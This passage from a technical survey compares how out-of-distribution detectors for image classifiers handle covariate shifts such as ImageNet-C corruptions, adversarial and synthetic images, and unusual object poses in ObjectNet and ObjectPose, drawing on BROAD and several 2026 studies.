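- **Adversarial attacks:** ImageNet images that two algorithms, PGD and AutoAttack, altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Each network also faces attacks computed against the other one.
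- **Synthetic images:** 25 pictures of each ImageNet class from each of two image generators, BigGAN and Stable Diffusion.
- **Corruptions:** defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow and brightness from ImageNet-C, all at severity 5.
- **Several known classes:** 2,000 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, each showing at least two of 17 classes that COCO shares with ImageNet.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested 17 existing scores with two networks. One was a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classified 74.2% of clean images correctly. The other was a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another, which classified 85.3% correctly. The original Mahalanobis method needs example OOD images to decide how much weight to give each layer. To avoid needing these examples, they used three simpler versions: the distance in the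 first block of layers, the distance in the last layer, and the unweighted average distance over all layers.

The table gives the AUROC in per cent for six of the scores, first with ResNet-50 and then with the transformer.

| Score | Novel classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corruptions | Several known classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 67.3 / 90.6 | 61.2 / 58.5 | 55.6 / 64.8 | 86.7 / 78.6 | 67.5 / 71.9 |
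| Energy | 73.8 / 95.5 | 59.6 / 59.7 | 57.7 / 65.9 | 91.1 / 83.8 | 61.6 / 71.3 |
| ViM | 81.6 / 95.8 | 62.9 / 56.9 | 53.3 / 61.0 | 87.0 / 79.8 | 49.0 / 68.5 |
| Mahalanobis, first block | 63.5 / 53.4 | 55.0 / 67.7 | 56.2 / 54.9 | 76.5 / 31.5 | 36.8 / 63.4 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 72.3 / 97.4 | 68.9 / 74.8 | 55.4 / 69.0 | 75.2 / 83.3 | 38.9 / 63.4 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 72.7 / 89.2 | 71.5 / 85.6 | 60.9 / 72.5 | 89.4 / 95.6 | 30.0 / 26.1 |

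Every score did poorly on at least one kind of shift. Full-strength corruption was among the easier kinds to detect, while adversarial and synthetic images were hard for most scores. Guille-Escuret and colleagues respond by combining several scores, aiming for both robustness and detection.

Some of the averages combine opposite results. With ResNet-50, MSP reached 69.8% on images from Stable Diffusion but only 41.4% on those from BigGAN, because the network tended to be more confident on BigGAN images than on real photographs. It also classified the BigGAN images more accurately, at 88.6%. PGD attacks aimed at the ResNet-50 produced wrong answers with high confidence, and MSP fell to 30.8%. The last-layer Mahalanobis score, which doesn't use the confidence, reached 88.2% on the same attacked images.

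### Is corruption easier to detect than novelty?

In the table, how well MSP detects corruptions compared with novel classes seems to depend on the network. It does far better on corruptions with ResNet-50 (86.7% against 67.3%) but worse with the transformer (78.6% against 90.6%).

Much of this reversal comes from ImageNet-O. The 67.3% is an average of 88.3% on iNaturalist, 84.9% on OpenImage-O and 28.6% on ImageNet-O. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-O for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2021). They took images of classes outside ImageNet-1K and kept only those that a ResNet-50 assigned to a known class with high confidence, which excluded the images that MSP would have caught with that kind of network.

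The other results on ImageNet-O fit this explanation. The last-layer Mahalanobis score reached 84.5% on ImageNet-O with the same ResNet-50, well above its 63.2% on iNaturalist. MSP reached 82.3% with the transformer, a kind of network not used in the selection.

Without ImageNet-O, MSP's average on novel classes with ResNet-50 rises to 86.6%, almost the same as its 86.7% on corruptions, so BROAD gives little reason to think that corruptions are easier to detect than novel classes with that network. The transformer's average rises to 94.7%, 16 points above its result on corruptions.

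A newer comparison, in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It also used a ResNet-50, with five novel-class sets that do not include ImageNet-O. MSP averaged 81.6% on the novel-class sets and 78.5% on ImageNet-C, while energy averaged 84.0% and 82.5%.

### Noise, blur, snow and brightness

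The four corruptions in BROAD differ greatly, even though all are at severity 5. This table compares the MSP score's AUROC with the classifier's accuracy on the same images. The last column gives Kozyra and Reinert's figures for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C, which they don't restrict to the highest severity.

| Corruption | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 AUROC | Transformer accuracy | Transformer AUROC | CIFAR-10-C AUROC |
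| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 5.7% | 94.9% | 42.9% | 85.7% | 63.4% |
| Defocus blur | 15.0% | 94.1% | 42.1% | 88.8% | 58.0% |
| Snow | 15.6% | 87.6% | 56.8% | 77.1% | 61.0% |
| Brightness | 55.6% | 70.3% | 76.1% | 62.8% | 53.2% |

As expected, MSP is best at detecting the corruptions that most reduce the classifier's accuracy. It rates an image as more likely to be out-of-distribution only when the classifier is less confident, and confidence usually falls less on corruptions the classifier handles well. The match isn't exact, since ResNet-50 is about equally inaccurate on defocus blur and snow, but MSP detects the blur more reliably.

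The same reasoning probably explains much of the difference between the networks. On all four corruptions, the transformer is more accurate and its MSP is a weaker signal. These figures are consistent with Li and colleagues' earlier argument that robustness and shift detection conflict, but the two networks differ in many ways, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

Brightness is the clearest example of a corruption that detectors struggle to notice. Photographs vary in brightness anyway, so a classifier learns to largely ignore it. With ResNet-50, none of the 17 detection scores got above 77% on brightness, even with the corruption at full strength. On CIFAR-10-C, brightness was the hardest of the 19 corruptions for both MSP and energy, followed by pixelation and JPEG compression. Impulse noise, low contrast and glass blur were the easiest, with energy scoring between 71% and 73%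 on them.

Mondal and colleagues added Gaussian noise at five strengths to ImageNet photographs and examined the ResNet-50's features. As the noise increased, most feature values shrank towards zero, as Kang and colleagues also saw, but the number of large spikes grew. A score can therefore respond to noise in more than one way.

A detector that does well on noise with one network and dataset may do poorly with another. ODIN, which divides the logits by a large constant and adjusts the pixels slightly before computing the MSP, detected Gaussian noise almost perfectly in BROAD with ResNet-50 (99.0%). On CIFAR-10-C it scored 44.0% on noise, which means it tended to rate noisy images as slightly more familiar than clean ones. On low contrast, however, it scored 80.2%, the best of the six detectors with published figures for each corruption.

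### Where in the network the corruption shows

With the transformer, the first-block Mahalanobis score averages 31.5% on corruptions, far below chance. It gets 62.5% on noise, 41.0% on blur, 15.4% on brightness and 7.0% on snow. Snow shifts the score strongly but in the wrong direction, so the clean image is rated more anomalous than the snowy one in 93% of pairs.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues do not explain this. A plausible reason is that snow and extra brightness wash out an image and so bring its first-block values closer to the training average. The score measures only the distance from that average. Reversing the score's sign would not fix the problem, because noise moves the score the other way and because, with ResNet-50, the unreversed score detects snow at 88.7% and noise at 98.3%. Blur is near or below chance with both networks, perhaps because it removes detail that the first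 layers would otherwise respond to.

Averaging the distances over all layers gives a very different result. With the transformer, this score reaches 95.6% on corruptions, the best of the 17. It reaches nearly 100% on noise, 99.7% on blur, 96.1% on snow and 86.3% on brightness. The transformer's layers therefore contain clear traces of the corruption, even though its confidence reflects them only weakly.

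Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, measured how well each block of a vision transformer separated 10,000 clean ImageNet images from 10,000 shifted ones. The middle blocks, roughly the third to the seventh, separated them best. They suggest that early blocks mainly record colours, edges and textures, which many datasets share, while late blocks mainly encode the class and discard other differences. If so, a detector that uses only the final features or the logits is poorly suited to detecting corruption.

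### Ordinary photographs from another source

All the corruptions in BROAD are extreme, but one of its control experiments involves a mild, natural shift. Guille-Escuret and colleagues wanted to be sure that detectors were responding to the presence of several classes in the COCO photographs, and not just to the fact that the photographs came from COCO. They therefore collected another 2,000 COCO images, each with only one of the 17 shared classes. (They ignored any people in the picture, so a person holding bananas counts as "banana".)

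All 17 scores were close to chance on these images, with AUROCs between 47% and 61% across the two networks. MSP reached 53% with both. Guille-Escuret and colleagues welcomed this result because it meant that the source of the photographs had little influence on their test of several classes. Under shift detection, however, it is a failure, because the images come from a different collection and the detectors barely distinguished them from ImageNet's. The shift may have been small, since for most classes the researchers chose the photographs in which the object filled the largest part of the frame, and those probably look much like ImageNet's.

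ImageNet-V2 gives similar results with more images. It contains new photographs of ImageNet's classes, collected by repeating the original procedure, so the two sets differ only subtly. Mondal and colleagues found that no detector scored above 59% on it with ResNet-50.

### Tests across all severities

Three studies from 2026 report a single score for CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C as a whole. Kozyra and Reinert used a ResNet-18, Mondal and colleagues a ResNet-50, and Gabetni and colleagues a vision transformer. The table shows the AUROC of five detectors that all three studies tested, with ImageNet-V2 for comparison.

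| Score | CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C, transformer | ImageNet-V2, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-V2, transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 61.2% | 78.5% | 74.7% | 58.5% | 57.5% |
| Energy | 62.6% | 82.5% | 73.7% | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| ViM | 60.5% | 84.9% | 76.3% | 57.3% | 57.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.5% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 56.4% | 58.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.8% | 69.1% | 75.1% | 51.7% | 58.6% |

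The choice of test set and network matters more here than the choice of score. On CIFAR-10-C, all five scores are weak and within four points of each other. With the same ResNet-18, MSP averaged 80.3% on five novel-class sets, so corruption was harder to detect than novel classes.

#### TASTE

Kozyra and Reinert designed their detector to ignore changes that make no difference to the classifier. It combines two gradients. The first, ∇f(x), shows how the probability f of the predicted class changes with each pixel. The other, ∇log p(x), shows which changes to the pixels would make the image more typical of the training data, and they estimate it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. The score is

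S_TASTE(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x).

The term Δf(x), the sum of the second derivatives of f, makes the score average zero over the training distribution. Statisticians call an expression with this property a Stein operator. A shift moves the average away from zero only to the extent that it lies in directions the classifier is sensitive to.

For example, suppose the input is two independent standard normal variables, x₁ and x₂, instead of an image, and the model computes f = x₂ − x₁. Then ∇f = (−1, 1), ∇log p = (−x₁, −x₂) and Δf = 0, so the score is x₁ − x₂. Adding 7 to both numbers changes neither f nor the score. An equally large shift, adding 7 to x₁ and subtracting 7 from x₂, changes f by 14 and raises the score by 14. Kozyra and Reinert ran a similar experiment with a small trained network. As they varied the direction of the shift, their score rose and fell with the network's error,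 while the probability of the data under the training distribution hardly changed. On images of handwritten digits, the score stayed near zero when they moved the digits sideways, which did not hurt accuracy, and rose when they rotated the digits, which reduced accuracy.

On the corruption sets, TASTE was no better than much simpler scores. It reached 61.9% on CIFAR-10-C, between MSP and energy, and 59.5% on CIFAR-10-P, where energy reached 61.1%. It had the highest overall average of the ten detectors mainly because it did well on adversarial images. Its FPR95 on CIFAR-10-C was the lowest of the ten but still 86.9%. Kozyra and Reinert count a flagged in-distribution image as a false positive, so catching 95% of the corrupted images would mean flagging most of the clean ones.

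Scoring a detector like this on shift detection puts it at a disadvantage, because accepting a harmless change counts as an error. One of Kozyra and Reinert's experiments points to this problem. When they dropped the classifier and used only the length of ∇log p(x), the AUROC rose slightly on CIFAR-10-C, to 63.6%, but fell from 76.5% to 44.5% on novel classes.

Kozyra and Reinert expected sideways movement to be largely harmless for convolutional networks, but on CIFAR-10-P it was the third easiest perturbation to detect, with an AUROC of 68.8% for energy, after rotation (73.5%) and shearing (70.0%). This may be because the images are only 32 pixels wide, so a small movement can push part of the object out of the frame. In their experiment with digits, Kozyra and Reinert had added a wide margin to keep the digits in the frame.

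#### Feature shaping

Mondal and colleagues study a family of detectors that pass each number in the feature vector through a simple function before the last layer turns the vector into logits. The detector then computes the energy score as usual. An earlier method of this kind, ReAct, cuts off unusually large values, because novel images tend to produce spikes. Researchers mostly found such functions by trial and error. Mondal and colleagues derive them by minimising a loss:

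L = −D_KL + α[I(Z; Z̃) − β·I(Z̃; Y)].

Here Z is the original feature, Z̃ is the reshaped one, and Y records whether the image is in- or out-of-distribution. D_KL measures how far apart the two groups' reshaped features are. I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The bracket penalises a reshaped feature for keeping details of the original and rewards it for keeping those that help tell the groups apart. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

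The best function depends on how OOD features are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution and α is large, the function flattens large values, much as ReAct does. If extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution, it also sets small values to zero. Since nobody knows the distribution in advance, Mondal and colleagues use a function made of three straight-line segments, with seven adjustable parameters, which can approximate these shapes. For ImageNet, they tuned the parameters on 5,000 known-class and 1,763 novel-class images, and used no corrupted images.

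The gain over plain energy was smaller on corrupted images than on novel classes. AUROC rose from 82.5% to 84.7% on ImageNet-C and from 84.0% to 89.0% on novel classes. The Gram score did best on ImageNet-C, at 88.0%, but reached only 72.5% on novel classes. It checks whether the correlations between features at several layers are within the range seen in training, so its success on ImageNet-C is further evidence that corruption is easiest to detect before the final layer.

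#### Detectors with and without examples of the shift

Gabetni and colleagues tested whether detectors can find covariate shift without any examples of it. Most of the 14 OOD scores they tried reached between 74% and 76% on ImageNet-C. One exception was ASH, a feature-shaping method that discards small values. It reached only 50.1%, although Mondal and colleagues had measured 83.9% for it with ResNet-50. Some general anomaly detectors, which model normal features and ignore the classifier's output, did better than any OOD score. The best, PaDiM, reached 85.6% on ImageNet-C but was at chance on ImageNet-V2, with 50.3%.

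They then gave their own method a pool of unlabelled images, half of them shifted. It starts from the images closest to and furthest from the clean training set, spreads these provisional labels to their neighbours in the transformer's sixth block, and finally trains a small classifier on the result. On ImageNet-V2 its AUROC was 96.3%. The best detector without examples, which used a diffusion model, had reached 63.0%. The transformer's features evidently do distinguish the two sets of photographs. (With pictures that look so similar, part of the difference may lie in how the makers of each set processed the files. Shift detection counts that as a shift like any other.)

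Training the method on one shift helps it detect some others, but does not prepare it well for corruption. After training on ImageNet-V2, it scored 91.0% on computer-generated pictures of ImageNet classes and 81.0% on ImageNet-R, which shows the classes in paintings, sketches and similar styles. On ImageNet-C it scored only 70.0%, less than MSP achieved with no examples. When trained on ImageNet-C and tested on ImageNet-V2, it scored 62.8%.

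### What an average over severities hides

None of the three studies breaks its results down by severity, and BROAD includes only severity 5. An average is a poor guide to how well detectors notice mild corruption, which is probably more common in practice.

If each severity has the same number of images and the clean images are the same throughout, the overall AUROC is simply the mean of the five separate ones:

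AUROC(all) = [AUROC(1) + AUROC(2) + AUROC(3) + AUROC(4) + AUROC(5)] / 5.

Suppose the scores of clean images are normally distributed and corruption raises every image's score by d standard deviations. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the five severities raise the score by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 standard deviations, the AUROCs are 57%, 64%, 76%, 86% and 92%. Their mean is 75%, close to what most detection scores achieved on ImageNet-C with the transformer. A reader who saw only the mean could easily miss that the detector is nearly useless at severity 1.

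The example also shows that a detector can respond to corruption and still have an AUROC near 50%. At severity 1, the detector rates every corrupted image as more likely to be out-of-distribution than its clean original. But the AUROC compares each corrupted image with all the clean images, whose scores differ from each other far more than corruption changes any one image's score.

When OOD images are the positives, FPR95 is the share of clean images flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of all the corrupted images. A fifth of the corrupted images have severity 1, so the detector can miss at most a quarter of these. Catching the rest requires a threshold so low that many clean images are flagged too. A high FPR95 can therefore come almost entirely from the mildest images, even when the AUROC for the same scores is respectable.

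The published averages set an upper limit for mild corruption if detection gets easier with severity, as *GEM-FI* found it generally does on CIFAR-10-C. In that case, neither the AUROC at severity 1 nor the mean over severities 1 and 2 can be higher than the average over all five severities. For the energy score with Kozyra and Reinert's ResNet-18, the limit is 62.6% over all corruptions, 55.8% for JPEG compression, 54.8% for pixelation and 53.9% for brightness. The AUROCs for mild corruption are probably lower.

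The noise in CIFAR-10-P is lighter than most of the noise in CIFAR-10-C, and Kozyra and Reinert found that three detectors did worse on it. For Gaussian noise, AUROC fell from 65.1% on CIFAR-10-C to 51.1% on CIFAR-10-P for energy, from 63.4% to 50.7% for MSP, and from 63.3% to 49.7% for the Mahalanobis score. The CIFAR-10-P scores are all close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The ImageNet results suggest a similar decline. With ResNet-50, energy scored 91.1% on BROAD's four corruptions at severity 5 and 82.5% on ImageNet-C as a whole. With a transformer, it scored 83.8% and 73.7%. The studies used different mixtures of corruptions and may have used different trained networks, so severity may not explain the whole gap.

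Mild corruption is much easier to detect in a batch of images than in a single one. Averaging the scores of 100 independent images divides the standard deviation by ten, so a corruption that raises each image's score by 0.25 standard deviations can be detected with an AUROC of 96%, compared with 57% for single images. Kozyra and Reinert suggest averaging their score over a test set. This would suit the ageing surveillance camera that Techapanurak and Okatani describe, because all its pictures deteriorate together, but it can't pick out one corrupted image among a hundred clean ones.

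## ObjectNet and other tests with unusual object poses

Covariate shift can come from an unusual pose or viewpoint as well as from blur or noise. A photograph can be sharp and well lit and still differ from the training data because the object lies on its side or the camera points at it from above. Ordinary test sets contain few such photographs because they mostly come from images that people chose to share online, which tend to show objects in their usual orientations and places. To remove this bias, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) chose at random how each object in *ObjectNet* should be photographed.

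### How workers took the photographs

The 5,982 workers came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and photographed objects in their own homes. For each picture, the software picked one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. Workers read the object's name but, with few exceptions, saw no picture of it, so that they wouldn't look for a typical example. An animation on the worker's phone then turned a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, into the required position. The box stayed on the screen while the worker lined up the object with it. Workers came within about 20 degrees of the requested rotation.

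Of the 95,824 photographs, 50,000 passed the checks. Many workers who didn't own an object had photographed a screen showing one, and Barbu and colleagues removed these pictures because they are very easy for classifiers. They told the checkers to keep objects that were merely hard to recognise.

ObjectNet covers 313 classes, all objects that a person can safely pick up or move indoors. ImageNet-1K shares 113 of these classes, which account for 18,574 of the images. ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using the images to adjust any model.

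### How much of the accuracy drop comes from pose

In 2019, six ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5 (2018), scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on the same classes in ImageNet. A ResNet-152 named 29% of the objects correctly. In a pilot test, seven people asked to list the objects in each scene scored about 95%.

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the controls on room, rotation and viewpoint. One of their arguments comes from retraining the last layer of the ResNet-152 on some ObjectNet images, a one-time exception to their rule against training on the dataset. Accuracy rose to 39% with eight images per class and to 50% with 64. On other datasets, eight images per class typically add about 37 points, so unfamiliarity with this style of photograph doesn't fully explain the network's low accuracy on ObjectNet.

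Their other argument relies on figures that exaggerate how much the room, rotation and viewpoint affect accuracy, though these settings may well matter. For each class, they ranked the rooms, rotations and viewpoints from best to worst by the ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged over the classes. The best and worst settings differed by about 15 percentage points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. But ranking within each class produces a gap even when the setting makes no difference, because measured accuracy varies by chance. In a class with 160 images, 40 from each room, and a true accuracy of 29% in every room, the best and worst rooms would differ by about 15 points on average. The same calculation gives about 10 points for the three viewpoints.

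Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, raised the different objection that many ObjectNet photographs show several objects, while ImageNet photographs usually show one close up. A classifier that names an object other than the labelled one is counted as wrong. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images of the shared classes and ran the classifiers on the contents of the box. This recovered 10 to 15 percentage points of the accuracy loss that Barbu and colleagues had reported. In Borji's own code, which started from a lower accuracy on the full images, the gain was 20 to 30 points. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Cropping also made three classifiers more accurate when Borji added noise, blur and other corruptions to ObjectNet images.

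A large gap remained even with the boxes, and some of it is due to the images themselves. *ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020), an earlier version of the analysis, lists wrong labels, objects half hidden by the hand holding them, and pictures that people can hardly recognise either. One container can be identified as pet food only by reading the packaging.

Locating the object is no easier for a network than naming it. Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, tested EfficientDet, a network that draws its own boxes, on 29 ObjectNet classes that also occur in COCO. Its average precision was 51.2 on COCO and 23.9 on ObjectNet. (Borji labelled only one object per picture, so if the network correctly found a second one, that could count against it.)

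The best recent networks no longer show the 40-to-45-point drop. *DINOv3* (2025) compares large networks by training a linear classifier on each one's features, using ImageNet's training images. The best three scored 80.2%, 79.0% and 78.6% on ObjectNet and between 88% and 89% on ImageNet, a gap of 9 to 11 points. The 80.2% came from the network in *Perception Encoder* (2025), which learned from 5.4 billion captioned images. This network can also classify without any ImageNet training, by picking the class name that best matches the picture. Used that way, it scores 88.2% on the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet and 85.4% on ImageNet itself. The higher ObjectNet score doesn't show that ObjectNet is easier, because the network chooses among far fewer names there. It scores 79.0% when choosing among all 313 ObjectNet classes.

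### Turning one object at a time

ObjectNet varies pose, room, clutter and camera together. To study pose by itself, Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, made a synthetic test set called ObjectPose. They took 3D models of 17 objects from ImageNet classes, such as a fire engine, a cannon and a park bench, and rotated each in steps of two degrees around three axes. They showed each object against two suitable photographic backgrounds and a plain grey one, which gave 27,540 images. The 1,683 images within 10 degrees of upright served as the comparison group. Abbas and Deny kept only objects that a ResNet-50 classified correctly more than 90% of the time when upright, so the networks' failures on the rotated images are unlikely to come from poor rendering.

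All 38 networks tested did worse on the unusual poses, by 14.5 to 45.5 points (29.5 on average). Neither the type of network nor the training method made much difference, but the amount of training data did. A large network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, had the smallest drop. It was trained on 300 million images, some deliberately rotated or sheared. A smaller network trained in the same way on the same images did no better than many networks trained on much less data, so network size mattered too.

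Abbas and Deny distinguish in-plane rotation, which turns an object like the hands of a clock and keeps the same side in view, from out-of-plane rotation, which can bring other sides into view. Their main test used out-of-plane rotations. Most networks did only slightly worse on these than on in-plane rotations, but all of them did worst when an out-of-plane rotation reached 90 degrees.

Most of the weaker networks were less accurate when Abbas and Deny rotated the whole picture than when they rotated only the object in-plane, but the best networks were more accurate. They interpret this to mean that an upright background helps weaker networks, whereas a rotated object in an upright scene confuses the best ones.

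Unusual poses get harder still in combination with other changes. With rotation around all three axes and a smaller object, the drop ranged from 24.5 to 78.2 points. For most networks, a simple product predicted the result well:

P(correct when rotated and shrunk) = P(correct when rotated) × P(correct when shrunk).

If a network is right 80% of the time on rotated objects and 70% of the time on small ones, multiplying these accuracies predicts that it will be right about 56% of the time on small rotated objects. If this rule extends to other changes, a classifier that handles several mild changes separately could fail when they are combined.

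The effect was much smaller on real photographs. Abbas and Deny tested the networks on about 10,000 frames from CO3D, a collection of videos that people made by walking around everyday objects. The frames came from ten classes that CO3D shares with ImageNet. Accuracy was 5.2 points lower on average than on the same classes in ImageNet-V2, though four networks did nearly as well on CO3D. ImageNet-V2 consists of new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, and accuracy on it was 10.4 points lower than on ImageNet, about twice the drop from the varied views. Walking around an object doesn't show it upside down, so the CO3D result is a better guide to ordinary changes of viewpoint than to objects that have fallen over.

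### Which ObjectNet images should a detector flag?

None of this work evaluates an OOD detector. ObjectNet provides two test sets for doing so. The 113 classes it shares with ImageNet test how a detector responds to familiar objects in unfamiliar poses and places. The other 200 classes, photographed in the same ways, are novel to an ImageNet classifier.

If a test uses all 50,000 images, the labelling rule determines how many of them a detector should flag. Under shift detection, it should flag all of them. Under new-class detection, it should flag only the 31,426 images of unshared classes. Under failure detection, it should flag those and the shared-class images that the classifier gets wrong. The total is then about 44,600 if the classifier is right on 29% of the shared-class images, like the ResNet-152, and about 33,600 if it is right on 88%. An AUROC "on ObjectNet" is therefore hard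 to interpret unless the paper also states the classes and the labelling rule.

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses only shared classes in its two ObjectNet tests. ObjectNet-104 covers all the shared classes, 104 by the paper's count, and ObjectNet-54 covers a subset of 54 whose objects have clearly separable parts. The detector should accept all the ObjectNet images and flag images from four other collections, which show scenes (SUN and Places), plants and animals (iNaturalist) and textures. Both tests measure new-class detection when the images of known classes are shifted. They show whether ObjectNet's poses and other peculiarities together make novel images harder to pick out, but not whether a detector notices an unusual pose.

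Their own detector, CoOD, works with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP's logit for a class is the similarity between the picture and a phrase such as "a photo of a teapot". CoOD adds an inspection of the parts:

1. A language model lists the visible parts of each class, such as a teapot's handle and spout.
2. The detector finds the region of the picture that best fits each part, blurs everything else, and checks how well the region matches the part's name.
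3. It matches points on these parts to points in stored training images of the class, then looks for a single geometric transformation that lines them all up.

The score is the sum of the second step's result and the weighted result of the third. A high score indicates a familiar object. Liu, Chang and colleagues chose ObjectNet to stress the third step. The transformation can account for a teapot that is tilted, shifted or smaller, but it can't supply the surfaces that an out-of-plane rotation reveals, because they were hidden in the stored picture.

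The table gives the AUROC in per cent for several scores with the standard CLIP network. The two columns in each pair use the same classes and the same sources of novel images. Only the photographs of known classes change, from ImageNet's to ObjectNet's.

| Score | ImageNet, 54 classes | ObjectNet, 54 classes | ImageNet, 104 classes | ObjectNet, 104 classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCM (MSP for CLIP) | 93.4 | 88.4 | 93.6 | 89.3 |
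| LogitGap | 90.8 | 83.5 | 90.6 | 84.2 |
| Maximum logit | 81.5 | 86.8 | 81.3 | 92.8 |
| ODIN | 92.8 | 91.7 | 93.6 | 95.1 |
| ViM | 84.5 | 84.9 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| CoOD | 98.4 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 93.6 |
| CoOD with outlier names | 98.6 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 99.2 |

MCM scores four or five points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, while the maximum logit scores five points higher on the smaller set and more than eleven points higher on the larger one. Energy's results are identical to the maximum logit's. In the 104-class test, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known-class images, MCM wrongly accepts 23.8% of novel images when the known classes come from ImageNet and 40.0% when they come from ObjectNet. For the maximum logit, the rate falls from 45.9% to 26.0%.

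An odd pose can hardly make a teapot more recognisable, so the gain must have another source, likely clutter. Nearly all the class names in this test are household objects, and a photograph of a kitchen counter probably resembles several of them. That would raise several logits, including the largest, and make the softmax less peaked. LogitGap, the largest logit minus the average of the others, falls by about as much as MCM or more, which fits this explanation. Ahmed and Courville's criticism of comparing whole datasets also applies, because every ObjectNet picture is an indoor snapshot of a household object and most pictures of novel classes look very different.

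Tuning CLIP's text prompts can reverse the result. With ID-like, a version of CLIP whose prompts are tuned on a few example images, MCM rises from 88.3% on ImageNet-104 to 95.8% on ObjectNet-104.

CoOD beats MCM in every column but loses about four points on ObjectNet, so some of what it checks depends on the pose or the setting. The last row adds names of things outside the known classes, so that a picture can also match "unknown" descriptions, and the loss almost disappears. This is encouraging, but scenes, plants and textures are easy to tell from household objects by name, so a novel kitchen utensil in an odd pose would be a harder test.

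These figures also allow a rough estimate for shift detection, with ImageNet's photographs to accept and ObjectNet's to flag. If the scores of all three groups of images are normally distributed with the same spread, then

AUROC(shift) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(A₁) − Φ⁻¹(A₂)),

where A₁ is the AUROC with ImageNet as the known images, A₂ is the AUROC with ObjectNet, and Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. For the 104 classes, this gives about 61% for MCM and 28% for the maximum logit. MCM would barely notice the shift, and the maximum logit would rate the ObjectNet pictures as more familiar than ImageNet's. Real scores are not so regular, so the estimate is good for the direction and little more.

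Even a direct measurement of detection on ObjectNet would mix the effect of pose with the effects of rooms, clutter and cameras. Detection results for pose alone are hard to find. The closest are for CIFAR-10-P, where rotation was the easiest perturbation for the energy score to detect. But rotating a flat image doesn't reveal new sides of an object, and it can leave artificial corners that a detector could pick up.

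### Why pose may be harder to notice than corruption

Noise adds fine grain to a picture and blur removes detail, but turning a chair over leaves the wood, edges and light looking ordinary and changes only their arrangement. Abbas and Deny similarly say that most common distortions alter texture locally, while pose changes the global structure of the image. Scores that rely on low-level statistics should therefore respond little to unusual poses. Detectors perform near chance on COCO photographs of single known classes, which shows that an ordinary photograph from a new source can have little effect on their scores.

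The network may also misclassify an unusually posed object with high confidence. Corruption tends to weaken the evidence for every class, whereas an unusual pose could provide good evidence for the wrong class. The best network in the ObjectPose study mistook a cannon rotated by 90 degrees for a harp, and a bicycle in many poses for a unicycle. If the cannon's logits resemble those of a typical harp, no logit-based score can detect the error. This is a hypothesis, because accuracy doesn't measure the network's confidence in its errors.

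Some measurements suggest that handling corruption and handling unusual poses are at least partly separate abilities. *DINOv3* reports that DINOv2 has a lower error score than SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-C (24.1 against 30.0) but is 12 points less accurate on ObjectNet.

Another test by Liu, Chang and colleagues gives more direct evidence, though it concerns structure, not pose. They used an image generator to make pictures of familiar objects with one part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle inside. The detector had to distinguish these from generated pictures of the same objects correctly assembled. MCM scored 54.5%, the maximum logit 59.6% and ViM 76.3%, while CoOD, which checks how the parts fit together, reached 94.2%. So an object with an obviously misplaced part can still get an ordinary confidence score, at least with CLIP.

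Other results count against this hypothesis. MCM's loss on ObjectNet means CLIP was generally less confident about these pictures than about ImageNet's, although clutter could explain that as well as pose. Kang and colleagues found that rotating images shrinks the signal in a network's later layers, much as noise does. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for particular views, such as a bicycle seen from an angle that hides one wheel, than for unusual poses in general.

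ObjectPose would be a good dataset for testing whether a classifier's confidence falls before its accuracy does, along with it, or not at all as objects rotate. Its upright and rotated images share the same 3D models, backgrounds and lighting, so a difference in their scores would come from the pose. The test would plot the AUROC against the rotation angle, separately for images the classifier gets right and wrong.

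Pose is also harder to prepare for than blur, because an engineer can blur an existing photograph but can't turn over the chair in it. Abbas and Deny point out that the alternatives are to collect a huge number of photographs of objects in odd positions or render them from a large library of good 3D models, which did not exist when they wrote. People building detectors face the same shortage of images when they try to find out which features change with pose and which change with class.

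## Telling novel classes from corrupted images of known classes

When the goal is to detect new classes, a score should not react strongly to noise or snow. If dog is a known class, the detector should rate a blurred image of a dog as more familiar than an image of an unknown class. The AUROCs here follow this rule unless stated otherwise.

### Full-spectrum detection on ImageNet

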